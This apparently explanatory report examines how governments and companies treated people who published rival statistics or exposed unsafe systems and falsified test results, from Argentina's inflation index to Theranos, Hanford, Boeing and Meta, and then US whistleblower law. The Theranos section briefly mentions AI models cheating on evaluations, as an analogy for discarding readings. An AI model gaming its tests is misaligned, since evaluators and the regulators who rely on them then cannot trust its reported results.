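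Ten years later, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026), INDEC planned to publish an index using a new method on February 10, 2026. INDEC's director resigned abruptly on February 2. The same day, the economy minister announced that the new index would not be published until the country had achieved "disinflation".

### Reputation suits, a statistics ban and arrests

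The state also tried to stop rival statistics in Turkey with a civil suit, in Tanzania with a criminal statute and in Venezuela with detention.

| | ENAG, Turkey | Statistics Act, Tanzania | Economists, Venezuela |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they disclosed | Monthly inflation estimates above the official rate | Any figures that disputed official ones | Inflation estimates and unofficial exchange rates |
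| To whom | The public | The public | The public |
| Did later evidence confirm it? | Still in dispute | The ban did not depend on accuracy | Broadly, in central bank data released in 2026 |
| Legal instrument | Civil suits by the statistics institute | A new criminal offence | Arrest, on grounds that are unclear |
| What protected them | An Ankara court | Pressure from lenders and local groups | Nothing at the time |
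| Outcome | First suit dismissed in 2022; result of the second unclear | Parliament softened the ban after about nine months | Official data returned after a change of president; unclear whether all are free |

#### Turkey

Veysel Ulusoy, an economics professor, leads the Inflation Research Group, known by its Turkish initials ENAG. Its academics have published their own inflation rate since September 2020, and it has always been higher than the rate from TurkStat, the state statistics institute. TurkStat sued, alleging that ENAG had "unfairly attacked" the institute and meant to damage its reliability. An Ankara civil court dismissed the suit on November 3, 2022, according to Bianet's *Court drops case against Inflation Research Group*. Ulusoy had told the judge that ENAG was not trying to compete with TurkStat.

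TurkStat then filed a second case. Ulusoy replied on Twitter that its managers should come to court this time and not "run away like last time", Bianet reported. The institute also sued the economist Mustafa Sönmez for insulting and defaming public officials in his criticism of its data. A different Ankara court rejected that claim at the first hearing, Genel reported in *Court rejects lawsuit filed by Turkish Statistical Institute against economist Mustafa Sönmez*.

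A judge can decide a suit over reputation without ruling on whose inflation rate is right, by finding that criticism of a public body is lawful whatever its accuracy. ENAG's win is therefore little evidence of whether its numbers are right. They differ greatly from TurkStat's, and no later government has opened the official records, as one did in Argentina. But TurkStat could burden its critics without winning, since each suit forced Ulusoy or Sönmez to mount a defence.

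#### Tanzania

In September 2018, Tanzania's parliament amended the Statistics Act to require the National Bureau of Statistics' approval for publishing any statistics and to ban figures "intended to invalidate, distort, or discredit official statistics". The Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, quotes a prison term of "not less than three years", while The Citizen's *It is no longer a crime to publish statistics in Tanzania* (2019) reports a penalty of a $6,000 fine or three years in prison.

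Under the law's wording, the offence depends on the publisher's intent and the figure's effect on an official one. Accuracy offered no defence, because a correct figure discredits a wrong official figure more thoroughly than an incorrect one could. Such a law can also deter people without many prosecutions. A charity planning a household survey, for example, could read the penalty and decide to ask different questions.

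The World Bank (2018) said on October 2 that it was "deeply concerned" and that Tanzania's amendments broke with the United Nations' principles on official statistics. The Bank had some leverage as a lender, although the Center for Global Development complained that it was still signalling support for the statistics office. Tanzania's Legal and Human Rights Centre argued that the amendments violated the constitution's guarantee of free expression.

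In June 2019 Tanzania's parliament removed the criminal penalties for disputing official figures, and the president signed the change on June 30. Human Rights Watch (2019) thought the outside pressure had worked, but said only that the amendment lifted "at least some restrictions". The pressure had focused on statistics, and the same package of bills proposed new limits on free association and expression in other laws.

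#### Venezuela

Venezuela's central bank had stopped publishing regular inflation figures, so by 2025 people relied on private sources. One of these, the site Monitor Dólar, published the unofficial exchange rate between the bolívar and the dollar. It stopped posting on May 27, and the authorities soon detained about 20 people linked to it, according to the Miami Herald. In June the economist Daniel Cadenas and a business manager, Gerardo Cacique, went missing. On June 12 the authorities arrested Rodrigo Cabezas, who had been finance minister under Hugo Chávez and had since become a critic.

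Caracas Chronicles' *Gregory Sanabria Wounded in El Helicoide, Other Political Prisoners Revolt* (2025) links the arrests to growing hostility towards the Venezuelan Finance Observatory, an independent group that had just put inflation at 26% for May and 105.5% for the year so far. An analyst told WLRN (2025) that the government believed it could stop the currency losing value by silencing the people who reported the unofficial exchange rate. This theory makes some sense because expectations do affect exchange rates, but it fails if people can see prices rising in the shops.

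According to FocusEconomics' *Maduro is gone. What's next for the economy of Venezuela?* (2026), US special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. The central bank then resumed publishing data. It put inflation for 2025 at 475.28%, MercoPress reported.

The official total allows a rough check of the observatory's figures. If prices had risen 105.5% by the end of May, they would have had to rise about 16% a month for the rest of the year to reach the bank's figure. That is well below the observatory's rate for May, so the two sources are at least compatible. There is more reason for caution about the bank's other numbers. *Country overview*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a Venezuelan news site that found it odd for the bank to claim economic growth alongside such inflation and falling oil revenue.

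### Secrecy law: Frank Grevil

Frank Grevil worked for Denmark's military intelligence service and wrote assessments of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. In early 2004 he gave classified reports to the newspaper Berlingske Tidende. The reports had informed the Danish government that there was "no reliable information on operational weapons of mass destruction" in Iraq. Denmark had backed the war, and the newspaper's articles called into question Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen's justification for doing so.

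The service sacked Grevil, and he admitted the leak. On November 30, 2004, a Copenhagen court sentenced him to six months in prison, according to AFP's *Danish officer jailed for leaking secret Iraq WMD reports to media* (2004). The International Press Institute and a BBC report preserved in News Sniffer's *Danes acquitted over Iraq secrets* give four months, which suggests an appeal court shortened the term.

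Prosecutors then charged the editor, Niels Lunde, and the reporters Michael Bjerre and Jesper Larsen, who faced up to two years in prison. The intelligence service said the leaks had harmed its relations with foreign agencies. On December 4, 2006, the court acquitted all three. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Journalists not guilty of leaking state secrets* reported that the judge held that "considerable public interest" outweighed the security concern.

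Both trials concerned the same documents, and the public had the same interest in reading them. But Grevil had broken a duty of secrecy that he accepted as a condition of his job, while the journalists had made no such promise. There is a reasonable case for treating them differently, because an intelligence service could not function if every analyst decided alone what to release. Still, it is odd that the author of a correct assessment went to prison for showing it to people who could lawfully print it. Of the cases here, his is the closest to that of an engineer who signs a confidentiality agreement and then gives their own test results to a journalist.

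### Computer law: Rebekah Jones

| | Frank Grevil | Rebekah Jones | Erika McEntarfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they disclosed | Classified assessments that found no reliable evidence of Iraqi weapons | Her claim that officials ordered her to manipulate COVID-19 data | The July 2025 US jobs report, with large downward revisions |
| To whom | A newspaper | The public, then a state commission | The public, as part of her agency's job |
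| Did later evidence confirm it? | Yes: searchers found no such weapons | The inspector general did not substantiate it | President Trump gave no evidence that the report was false |
| Legal instrument | Dismissal; prosecution under secrecy law | Dismissal for insubordination; a computer-access charge | Removal by the president |
| What protected them | Nothing | Provisional whistleblower status | A four-year term, which did not stop the removal |
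| Outcome | Prison sentence within a year of the leak | Agreement with prosecutors, about two and a half years after her dismissal | Out of office the same day |

Jones managed the online dashboard on which Florida's health department published its COVID-19 figures. The department dismissed her in May 2020. She said she had refused to manipulate the data to support Governor Ron DeSantis's plan to reopen the state. The department said it had fired her for insubordination after several reprimands. She set up a rival dashboard and, in July, filed a whistleblower complaint.

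She accused officials of telling her to falsify numbers and of keeping from the public some of the accurate data that epidemiologists were collecting. The Miami Herald places the second accusation at the heart of her claim. Press coverage often merged the two, but evidence that officials withheld data would not establish that they told her to falsify numbers.

The state inspector general examined both allegations and reported in 2022. He found insufficient evidence of falsification and called that allegation "unsubstantiated", according to a CNN report by Contorno and Wolfe. He exonerated the officials over removing data from public view because the removal had broken no "governing directive". That finding does not establish whether removing the data misled anyone. The 268-page report also found no retaliation, according to WLRN's *Investigation* (2022).

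Jones declined an interview with the investigators but answered their questions in writing and sent a 530-page rebuttal. She argued that ordering staff to hide data in a public health crisis should be illegal if it isn't already. Her supporters can fairly point out that the inspector general was part of the state government she had accused. But she had the chance to provide evidence of an instruction to falsify a figure, and the investigators found none.

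A year earlier, *The “Florida COVID-19 Whistleblower” Story* (Florida Governor's Office, 2021) quoted a magazine article accusing Jones of leading millions of people to think the state's record rested on fraud. The document is political advocacy and also attacks other states' lockdowns. But its complaint about the rival dashboard raises a fair point, that a different way of counting cases can make an honest official total look false.

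Florida's Commission on Human Relations accepted that the violation Jones alleged was of a kind that qualified her for whistleblower protection. Jones later overstated this finding. The commission did not say she had demonstrated a violation (Swann, 2022, *Rebekah Jones misrepresents findings of state investigation in Instagram post*).

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Jones with unauthorised access to a state computer system after her dismissal. A trial would have been about a login and a message, so no verdict could have shown whether the dashboard was misleading. The case did not go to trial, and in December 2022 Jones and the prosecutors signed an agreement that deferred the prosecution. Prosecutors may have had good grounds for the charge, and the state may also have been glad to bring it.

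### Removal without a charge: Erika McEntarfer

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for the two previous months. A few hours later, a reporter asked its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, to comment on a social media post in which President Donald Trump called for her firing. She did not believe it until she found a short email from the White House, according to Treasury & Risk's *Former BLS chief recounts shock of getting fired over jobs data* (2025). According to Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025), the bureau confirmed that day that she had been "terminated" and named William Wiatrowski as acting head.

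Trump said the report was "rigged" but offered no evidence. McEntarfer had begun a four-year term in January 2024 (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*). Senators from both parties had voted to confirm her, including JD Vance, now vice president, and Marco Rubio, now secretary of state (Hussein and Olson, 2025, *Erika McEntarfer, the BLS head fired by Trump, got bipartisan support*).

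The Danish economist Lars Christensen called the episode "the Argentinisation of American data" (Quartz, 2025). It resembles Bevacqua's dismissal in 2007, but only in part. Argentina's government replaced the person who computed the index with an ally, and the published rate dropped at once. Trump removed an appointee who headed an agency of career staff, and one of those staff temporarily replaced her, so the dismissal could punish her without changing the statistics.

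McEntarfer's case left less for a court to examine than any other here. The Argentine authority had to cite a statute, and it lost because the statute did not apply. Danish prosecutors had to prove a leak. Trump could fire McEntarfer without proving anything about the jobs report, and because nobody charged her with anything, no verdict could clear her. She kept her liberty and her reputation among economists, but she lost her job faster than anyone else in this section except, perhaps, Bevacqua.

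### Which laws produced convictions, and what ended the cases

Grevil is the only person in these cases whom a court is known to have convicted over a disclosure. In his case, the court asked whether he had permission to release a document. In Georgiou's, which led to a conviction that stood for eight years, the court asked whether he had permission to send a number without a board vote. Neither court had to find that a figure was false. When governments attacked the figures themselves, as misleading advertising in Argentina or an unfair attack in Turkey, judges rejected the claims in every ruling reported here.

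The likely reason is that a lack of permission is easy to prove. A prosecutor can point to a classification stamp or a missing vote, and the defendant may admit it, as Grevil did. To show that an inflation estimate is misleading, a government has to defend its own index in court. Moreno avoided that by letting INDEC judge the consultancies' methods, but this worked only until the firms reached an independent judge.

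Courts ended the Argentine fines after about two years and dismissed TurkStat's first suit against ENAG, though TurkStat then filed another. Argentine courts took longer over the criminal charges. After changes of government, Bevacqua got her job back and Venezuela published an inflation rate, neither of which courts had achieved. These gains were not secure, since Bevacqua was removed again two months later and Argentina's new index was delayed in 2026. Tanzania's government backed down from its own ban under scrutiny from foreign lenders.

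Jones's agreement with prosecutors ended her case and spared both sides the risk of a trial, but it settled none of the questions that had made the case famous. Anyone who wants to know whether the data were manipulated still has to rely on the inspector general's report and her rebuttal.

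## Engineers and laboratory staff who reported unsafe systems or false test results

Governments could prosecute Frank Grevil and Rebekah Jones, but a private employer can only sue, threaten to sue or dismiss someone. The state usually gets involved later, as a regulator or judge. Disputes over AI evaluations are more like disputes with private employers than like fights over inflation rates, because the company runs its own tests, and regulators, customers and investors rely on the results it reports.

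### Tesla's suit against Martin Tripp

In the first half of 2018, Tesla was falling short of its goal of building 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. Martin Tripp, a process technician at its battery factory near Reno, Nevada, gave reporters internal data about delays and wasted material. According to Electrek, he also said that Tesla had put punctured battery cells into cars that it delivered to customers. Tesla fired him in June and then sued him. Autoblog (2020) reported that the company accused him of writing software to hack into its manufacturing system, stealing trade secrets and making false claims to reporters about what he had taken.

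In July, Tripp sent a tip to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that enforces the rules on what listed companies tell investors. The tip repeated the battery allegation and added a claim that Tesla had overstated Model 3 production. US securities law protects employees who report such things to the SEC, but Tesla had already fired him in June, so the tip could hardly have been the reason. It does not appear to have led to a public SEC case.

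Tesla demanded $167 million. According to Electrek, most of that was for the fall in the company's share price after the data came out. On that theory, people owe more for leaks that investors care more about, so someone who exposed a dangerous defect would owe more than someone who exposed a trivial one. In September 2020 Judge Miranda Du ruled for Tesla on most of the disputed points but found that it had not proved those damages.

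She also rejected Tripp's counterclaim that Tesla had defamed him, because the company had not acted with "actual malice", according to BM.GE. In US law, that means knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is. Public figures must prove actual malice to win a defamation claim, and Tripp had become a public figure largely through his dispute with Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk.

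On November 30, 2020, Du approved a settlement in which Tripp agreed to pay $400,000, less than 0.25% of the original demand. *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud* (Chiem, 2020) and *Ex-Tesla employee who tussled with Elon Musk must pay up* (Burnson, 2020) both give that sum, while a site that covers Tesla put it at $425,000. Tripp also admitted stealing trade secrets, according to Law Commentary's *Former Tesla employee to pay $400,000 to end lawsuit over tips*.

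The production delays Tripp described were real, and Musk himself had talked of "production hell". Tesla denied that punctured cells had reached customers. The lawsuit gave little reason to investigate whether they had, because Tesla's main claims concerned how Tripp got the data and whom he gave it to.

### The discarded readings at Theranos

Theranos, a California start-up, said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Doctors and patients relied on its test results, but most of the evidence that its machines worked came from its own laboratory. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, saw how staff produced that evidence.

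A medical laboratory checks its machines with control samples, which contain a known amount of a substance. If a reading falls too far from the known value, staff have to find the fault before they test patients. Cheung testified in 2021, at the fraud trial of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes, that the company threw out outlying readings so that its tests would pass these checks. The lab had no rules about which readings to discard, and she likened the practice to "cherry-picking", MassDevice reported.

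Suppose a control sample should read 10 and a machine gives 9.8, 10.1, 15 and 16. The average is 12.7, which is far too high. If staff drop the two highest readings, the average is 9.95 and the machine passes. They can choose which readings to drop because they know the control's correct value, but they don't know the correct value for a patient's blood, and the machine is still as erratic as before.

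Cheung said that about 30% of the prostate cancer tests were inaccurate and that thyroid tests failed more than half the time. Laboratories can legitimately discard outliers under statistical rules, but they have to set those rules before they see the readings. AI evaluators face a similar choice when they decide how to score runs in which a model cheated.

Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state, sat on the company's board. In early 2014 the younger Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator, then emailed his concerns to Holmes. Her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, sent a scathing reply, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time. In 2015 both spoke to the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou.

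Theranos's lawyers, from the firm of the prominent US litigator David Boies, confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him for months to sign a statement and name Carreyrou's other sources. He refused. The Journal reported in 2016 that he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. Cheung received a letter accusing her of disclosing trade secrets and threatening a lawsuit. It came to an address where she had been staying only briefly, and she concluded that someone was following her. Theranos never sued either of them, but responding to its threats cost the Shultz family about as much as Tripp paid after losing most of his case.

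In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. CMS inspectors visited the Theranos lab in Newark, California, that month. They concluded that its practices posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety" (Business Insider, *'A very damning letter'*). The lab had kept testing patients despite erratic quality-control results, and over six months 81 patients received blood-cell results without adequate controls (Groden, 2016, *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*).

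The inspection report ran to 147 pages, and Theranos faced a fine of $10,000 a day, according to G2 Intelligence's *Theranos Faces New Challenges and Increasing Federal Scrutiny*. On July 7, 2016, CMS imposed sanctions that included revoking the lab's certificate and barring Holmes from running a laboratory for two years (The Dark Report, 2016).

Theranos replied that the survey did not reflect "the current state of the lab" (Nusca, 2016). According to FDAnews, the company also pointed out that CMS had made no finding on several allegations in the press, including that the company manipulated data to make its machines look accurate. The inspectors had found that the lab tested patients when its checks were failing, but they had not caught anyone deleting readings. Stronger confirmation came later in 2016, when Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines. In January 2022 a jury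 convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

### Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for US nuclear weapons and left millions of gallons of radioactive sludge in leaking underground tanks. The Department of Energy hired the engineering company Bechtel to build a $13 billion plant that would turn the sludge into glass, and Bechtel hired a smaller firm, URS. Walter Tamosaitis, a URS manager, led a team of 100 scientists and engineers designing the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hanford nuclear weapons site whistle-blower wins $4.1-million settlement* (2015).

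He also led a review that identified 28 technical problems with the plant. The project had declared 27 of them "closed", meaning resolved, by October 2009, according to Sheridan Law Firm's *Justice for Hanford Whistleblower*, an account by the lawyers who represented him. The remaining problem was whether the plant's tanks could keep the sludge mixed. If heavy particles settle, plutonium can collect at the bottom of a tank, and the sludge can trap hydrogen, which is explosive. Tamosaitis was unhappy with the mixing results and refused to sign off on the work, according to Global Construction Review's *'Vindicated' nuclear whistleblower wins $4.1m settlement from URS*.

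URS removed him from the project in July 2010. It kept him on the payroll but gave him no meaningful work for 15 months, according to his lawyer in ExchangeMonitor's *Hanford Whistleblower Agrees to $4.1 Million Settlement* (2015). His new office was a basement room with cardboard boxes and plywood for furniture. The Los Angeles Times dates his warning to 2011, probably by mistake, because the legal complaint he filed that year was about a removal that had already happened.

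He filed under the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. A federal court dismissed his case, but in November 2014 an appeals court revived it and cleared the way for a jury trial in July 2016, according to ENR, an engineering magazine. URS had laid him off in 2013. On August 12, 2015, he settled for $4.1 million. Type Investigations (2015) reported that AECOM, which had bought URS, admitted no wrongdoing and had good reason to avoid more publicity about the case.

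No jury decided why URS moved Walter Tamosaitis to a basement office, but the timing and the choice of office are hard to explain away. He had convinced federal officials that the Hanford waste treatment plant had major flaws, and work on it stopped in 2012, three years before his settlement.

| | Martin Tripp, Tesla | Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, Theranos | Walter Tamosaitis, URS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
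| What they disclosed | Production delays, waste and, he said, punctured battery cells | Discarded quality-control readings and unreliable blood tests | Doubts that the plant could mix its sludge safely |
| To whom | Reporters, then the SEC | Managers, a reporter, and state and federal laboratory regulators | Managers, then federal officials |
| Did later evidence confirm it? | Delays, yes; the cells remain in dispute | Yes: a federal inspection and two years of voided results | Yes: work on the plant stopped in 2012 |
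| Legal instrument | Dismissal; suit over hacking and trade secrets | Threats to sue over trade secrets | Removal from the project, then a layoff |
| What protected them | Tesla's failure to prove its damages | Family money, in Shultz's case; Theranos never sued | A nuclear-safety statute and an appeals court |
| Outcome | Paid $400,000 after about two and a half years | Legal bills above $400,000; sanctions on the lab ten months after Cheung's letter | Received $4.1 million after five years |

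### John Barnett at Boeing

Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years, in his later years there as a quality manager at the South Carolina factory that builds the 787 airliner. He told his supervisors about discarded metal shavings that could have cut the flight-control wiring, and about problems with up to a quarter of the aircraft's oxygen systems, according to Newsday's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*.

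He retired in 2017 and pursued a complaint that Boeing had retaliated against him. Under US law, such complaints go to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which also handles retaliation claims in aviation and many other industries. After retiring, he shared his safety concerns with journalists.

In 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, upheld part of what he said, finding that the factory had lost track of at least 53 defective parts. Boeing says it reviewed and addressed his concerns years ago. In March 2024, seven years after he filed a separate retaliation complaint, lawyers were still questioning him under oath in Charleston. He died on March 9, aged 62, during a break in that questioning, and the authorities ruled his death a suicide, according to AVweb's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case*.

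Six weeks earlier, after a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, he had told an interviewer that the problems went beyond one model. He described "inspection steps removed, and issues being ignored", according to Fortune (2024). His mother and brothers continued his retaliation case. On March 19, 2025, his estate also sued Boeing for wrongful death, arguing that what he went through at the company had led to his illness and death. Fortune (2025) reported that David Boies, whose firm had threatened Shultz and Cheung on behalf of Theranos ten years earlier, had joined the family's legal team.

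The two sides told the court in May 2025 that they had settled. A filing that September showed Boeing would pay at least $50,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). Boeing denied that anything it did had contributed to his death. A suicide rarely has a single cause, and the settlement did not decide whether Boeing contributed to this one. No reported ruling has decided whether Boeing retaliated against him.

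### Attaullah Baig and Meta

Baig worked on security at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, from 2021 to 2025. He says he was head of security, while the company says he was a software engineering manager with several layers of security staff above him. His lawyer sent reporters emails in which Meta employees called him head of security, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

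He says an internal test soon after he arrived showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers could move or steal users' data without leaving a trace. He also says intruders were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day. In January 2024 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the central security team had falsified security reports to hide its decisions not to fix known risks. If that is true, it closely resembles an evaluation failure at an AI company.

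CyberScoop's *Former WhatsApp security manager sues company for privacy violations, professional retaliation* describes how the manager connects his treatment to his warnings. Three days after he first raised his concerns, he says, his supervisor told him he was performing badly, despite having praised his focus three months earlier. Later ratings cited his security complaints as a reason for marking him down. When executives asked for a written report on the problems, the same supervisor allegedly called it "the worst doc I have seen in my life".

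In November 2024 Baig sent a tip to the SEC and complained to OSHA, and in December he told Zuckerberg about the SEC tip. Meta told him in February 2025 that he was on a list of performance-based layoffs. Bloomberg Government dates his firing to February and CyberScoop to April 11, probably because he got the news in February and left in April.

WhatsApp's vice-president of communications called the lawsuit "a familiar playbook" in which someone loses a job for poor performance and then goes public with distorted claims. OSHA had sided with Meta in a letter of February 2025, writing that Baig's warnings probably were not legally protected and that Meta's repeated concerns about his work had broken any link between the warnings and how the company treated him.

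His bad reviews started in 2022, two years before he approached any regulator, so the SEC tip can't have caused them. But he says they began within days of his first internal warnings. If so, they support his case rather than Meta's.

Baig sued in September 2025 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a corporate fraud law that lets a complainant sue in federal court if the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days. Meta says the department dismissed his complaint, and Baig says it never made a final decision. Both can be true, because the dismissal letter gave him the right to appeal.

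On March 23, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's retaliation suit against Meta. According to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, she found that his cybersecurity reports did not concern internal accounting controls, which the securities rules cover. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reported that he had also not described the elements of securities or wire fraud. Many of his warnings were about a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, which does not enforce the securities rules. Beeler did not have to decide whether WhatsApp was insecure or why Meta had fired him.

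The judge allowed WhatsApp's former security head to amend his complaint. By autumn 2026, Meta was asking her to permanently dismiss the fourth version. Meta argued that he was repeating theories she had already rejected and still had not shown that the managers he blames knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. Having told Zuckerberg may not help him if other people made the decision he is suing over.

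### Two anonymous researchers at Meta

Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge studied how people used Meta's products, DeFriez mainly in virtual reality and Sevedge in wearable devices. In May 2025 they and four former colleagues gave Congress documents and statements alleging that Meta suppressed research on risks to children. DeFriez and Sevedge still worked at Meta and used pseudonyms. Their lawyers say that Meta dismissed them both in 2026. Grassley (2026), the US senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, published the letter in which the lawyers made this claim when he asked Meta for an explanation.

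They complained mainly about tests that were never run. They say managers told them to avoid research that could expose Meta to liability under a children's online privacy law. The letter also cites a press report that a Meta lawyer had advised a researcher not to collect data showing that children were using the company's virtual-reality headsets. If a company never runs a test, it has no bad result to misreport, so an employee who objects can't point to a false figure.

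The lawyers also describe how Meta could have identified the two men. The statements detailed their jobs and the concerns they had raised internally. Reporters had shown Meta a document containing a message sent to DeFriez personally. Meta kept records of which employees opened which files, and at least one document the men gave the committee carried a watermark unique to an employee. In a lawsuit, Meta also asked a former colleague to identify them, and the court upheld his objection.

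DeFriez shared a newspaper article about the disclosure on an internal message board in September 2025, and human-resources staff deleted the post. Meta gave DeFriez notice in January 2026, citing a reorganisation, and dismissed Sevedge in May. Each was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time, according to the letter. These are one side's allegations. Access records would show only that Meta could have identified the men, and a court would have to decide whether it did identify them and whether the reorganisation was a pretext.

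### Mark Forkner, charged over what he did not report

Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. His team supplied information to the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft. Boeing wanted that group to agree that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, because the expense would make the aircraft harder to sell.

The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. The FAA group believed that it worked only at high speeds. In November 2016 Forkner noticed in a simulator that it was operating at low speeds as well, and he wrote to a colleague, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what the group had been told. The group's 2017 report on training left out MCAS, and so did the manuals that airlines gave their pilots. MCAS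 played a part in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. That October a grand jury indicted Forkner on six counts of fraud. Prosecutors said he had deliberately hidden the change from the FAA and so cheated the airlines that bought the aircraft. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had never told him of the change, that he had mistaken the simulator's behaviour for a fault, and that prosecutors were making him a scapegoat.

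The judge dropped two counts before trial because they concerned fraud involving aircraft parts, and he did not accept that software was a part. On March 23, 2022, a Texas jury acquitted Forkner of the other four in less than two hours.

Forkner was the only individual prosecutors charged over the MAX. He had not designed MCAS or decided how it should work, but he wrote to the regulator, so prosecutors had his messages. Anyone who passes a company's test results to a regulator is in a similar position if they later learn that a result is wrong. Forkner's acquittal means only that prosecutors could not prove fraud. It does not settle whether he should have told the FAA what he had seen. An employee in his place who did speak up would have risked retaliation like that against Tamosaitis.

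| | John Barnett, Boeing | Attaullah Baig, Meta | DeFriez and Sevedge, Meta | Mark Forkner, Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they disclosed | Metal shavings near wiring, faulty oxygen systems, lost parts | Weak security and, he said, falsified security reports | Research on children that, they said, Meta suppressed | Nothing; prosecutors said he hid a change to MCAS |
| To whom | Managers, regulators, then journalists | Managers, the SEC and OSHA | Managers, then Congress, anonymously | The FAA group that sets pilot training |
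| Did later evidence confirm it? | In part, by the FAA | Not yet tested in court | Not yet tested in their own case | MCAS did work at low speeds; his intent was in dispute |
| Legal instrument | By his account, retaliation that drove him out | Dismissal for poor performance | Dismissal in a reorganisation | Six criminal charges |
| What protected them | An aviation statute, without a decision in his lifetime | Nothing so far | Pseudonyms, for about eight months | A judge and a jury |
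| Outcome | Died in 2024, seven years into his case; Boeing paid his family at least $50,000 | Suit dismissed in 2026, then refiled; still open | Senate inquiry opened in July 2026 | Acquitted five months after the indictment |

### Going to a regulator or to the press

These few cases differ most clearly in who faced a lawsuit. Tesla sued Tripp and Theranos threatened Shultz and Cheung after information had reached reporters. URS, Boeing and Meta did not sue Tamosaitis, Barnett or Baig, who took their complaints to government agencies. US trade-secret law gives employers a reason not to sue people who go to agencies, since it protects those who confidentially tell officials about a suspected crime but not those who tell a reporter.

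Reporting to the government did much less to protect anyone's job. Meta dismissed Baig within months of his SEC tip, and it dismissed DeFriez and Sevedge even though they had hidden their names. Barnett died before his complaint was decided. Tamosaitis won a large sum, but only after five years and an appeal.

Whether a problem was fixed seems to have depended mostly on which agency received the report. Cheung wrote to the agency whose rules Theranos was breaking, which had the power to enter the laboratory and close it. She had already left the company, so inspectors could act without waiting for an employment dispute to be settled. Baig complained about users' privacy to an agency that protects investors. His retaliation suit failed, at least at first, because the law he relied on protects reports about fraud on investors.

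The press still mattered at Theranos. Shultz's anonymous complaint to New York in 2014 seems to have had no effect, and Cheung wrote to CMS only after she had spoken to Carreyrou and received the lawyers' letter. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015, during the federal inspection, so it is impossible to separate the effect of Cheung's letter from that of the publicity.

Tripp went to the press before the SEC, the opposite order to Baig. Going to the SEC first might have spared him the claims about what he told reporters, but probably not the hacking claim, which did not depend on who received the data.

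## What statutes and courts have protected

Attaullah Baig and Walter Tamosaitis sued under different laws because no general federal law forbids dismissing someone for exposing bad data. US employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and Congress has protected whistleblowers industry by industry, often after a scandal. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* collects these laws, each of which specifies whom it protects and sets its own procedure.

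Judges must decide whether a law covers the employee, the subject of the report and whoever received it, and then whether the report led to the punishment. An employee who fails on any of these points loses, even if the data are accurate.

### Who spoke

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law Baig used, in 2002 after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that Enron's outside lawyers had told the company that the law then generally allowed its efforts to "quiet" whistleblowers. According to OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* page, the act covers companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, along with subsidiaries included in their accounts. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act also protects employees of private contractors that work for such companies. A start-up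 owned by private investors, as Theranos was, mostly falls outside the act.

Deciding whom a law protects can take years. The Department of Labor's *Administrative Review Board Decisions* include an appeal by an employee of Tata Chemicals North America in a case with a 2020 case number. In June 2026 the board was still ruling on whether the company was the kind of affiliate that Sarbanes-Oxley covers.

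The aviation and nuclear statutes cover employers by industry, whether or not they are listed on a stock exchange. The aviation act of 2000 protected employees of airlines and their contractors, and in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress explicitly added aircraft manufacturers. The nuclear act covers licensed plants and Department of Energy contractors, which is why Walter Tamosaitis could use it. California's Labor Code section 1102.5 is broader than any of these because it applies to nearly every employer in the state.

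Government employees can also invoke the First Amendment, which restricts the government but not private companies. The Supreme Court narrowed that protection in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006). Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, concluded that a sheriff's deputy had misrepresented facts to obtain a search warrant. He wrote a memo recommending that his office drop the case, and said his superiors then reassigned him and denied him a promotion. The court held, five to four, that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties, because they are not speaking as citizens.

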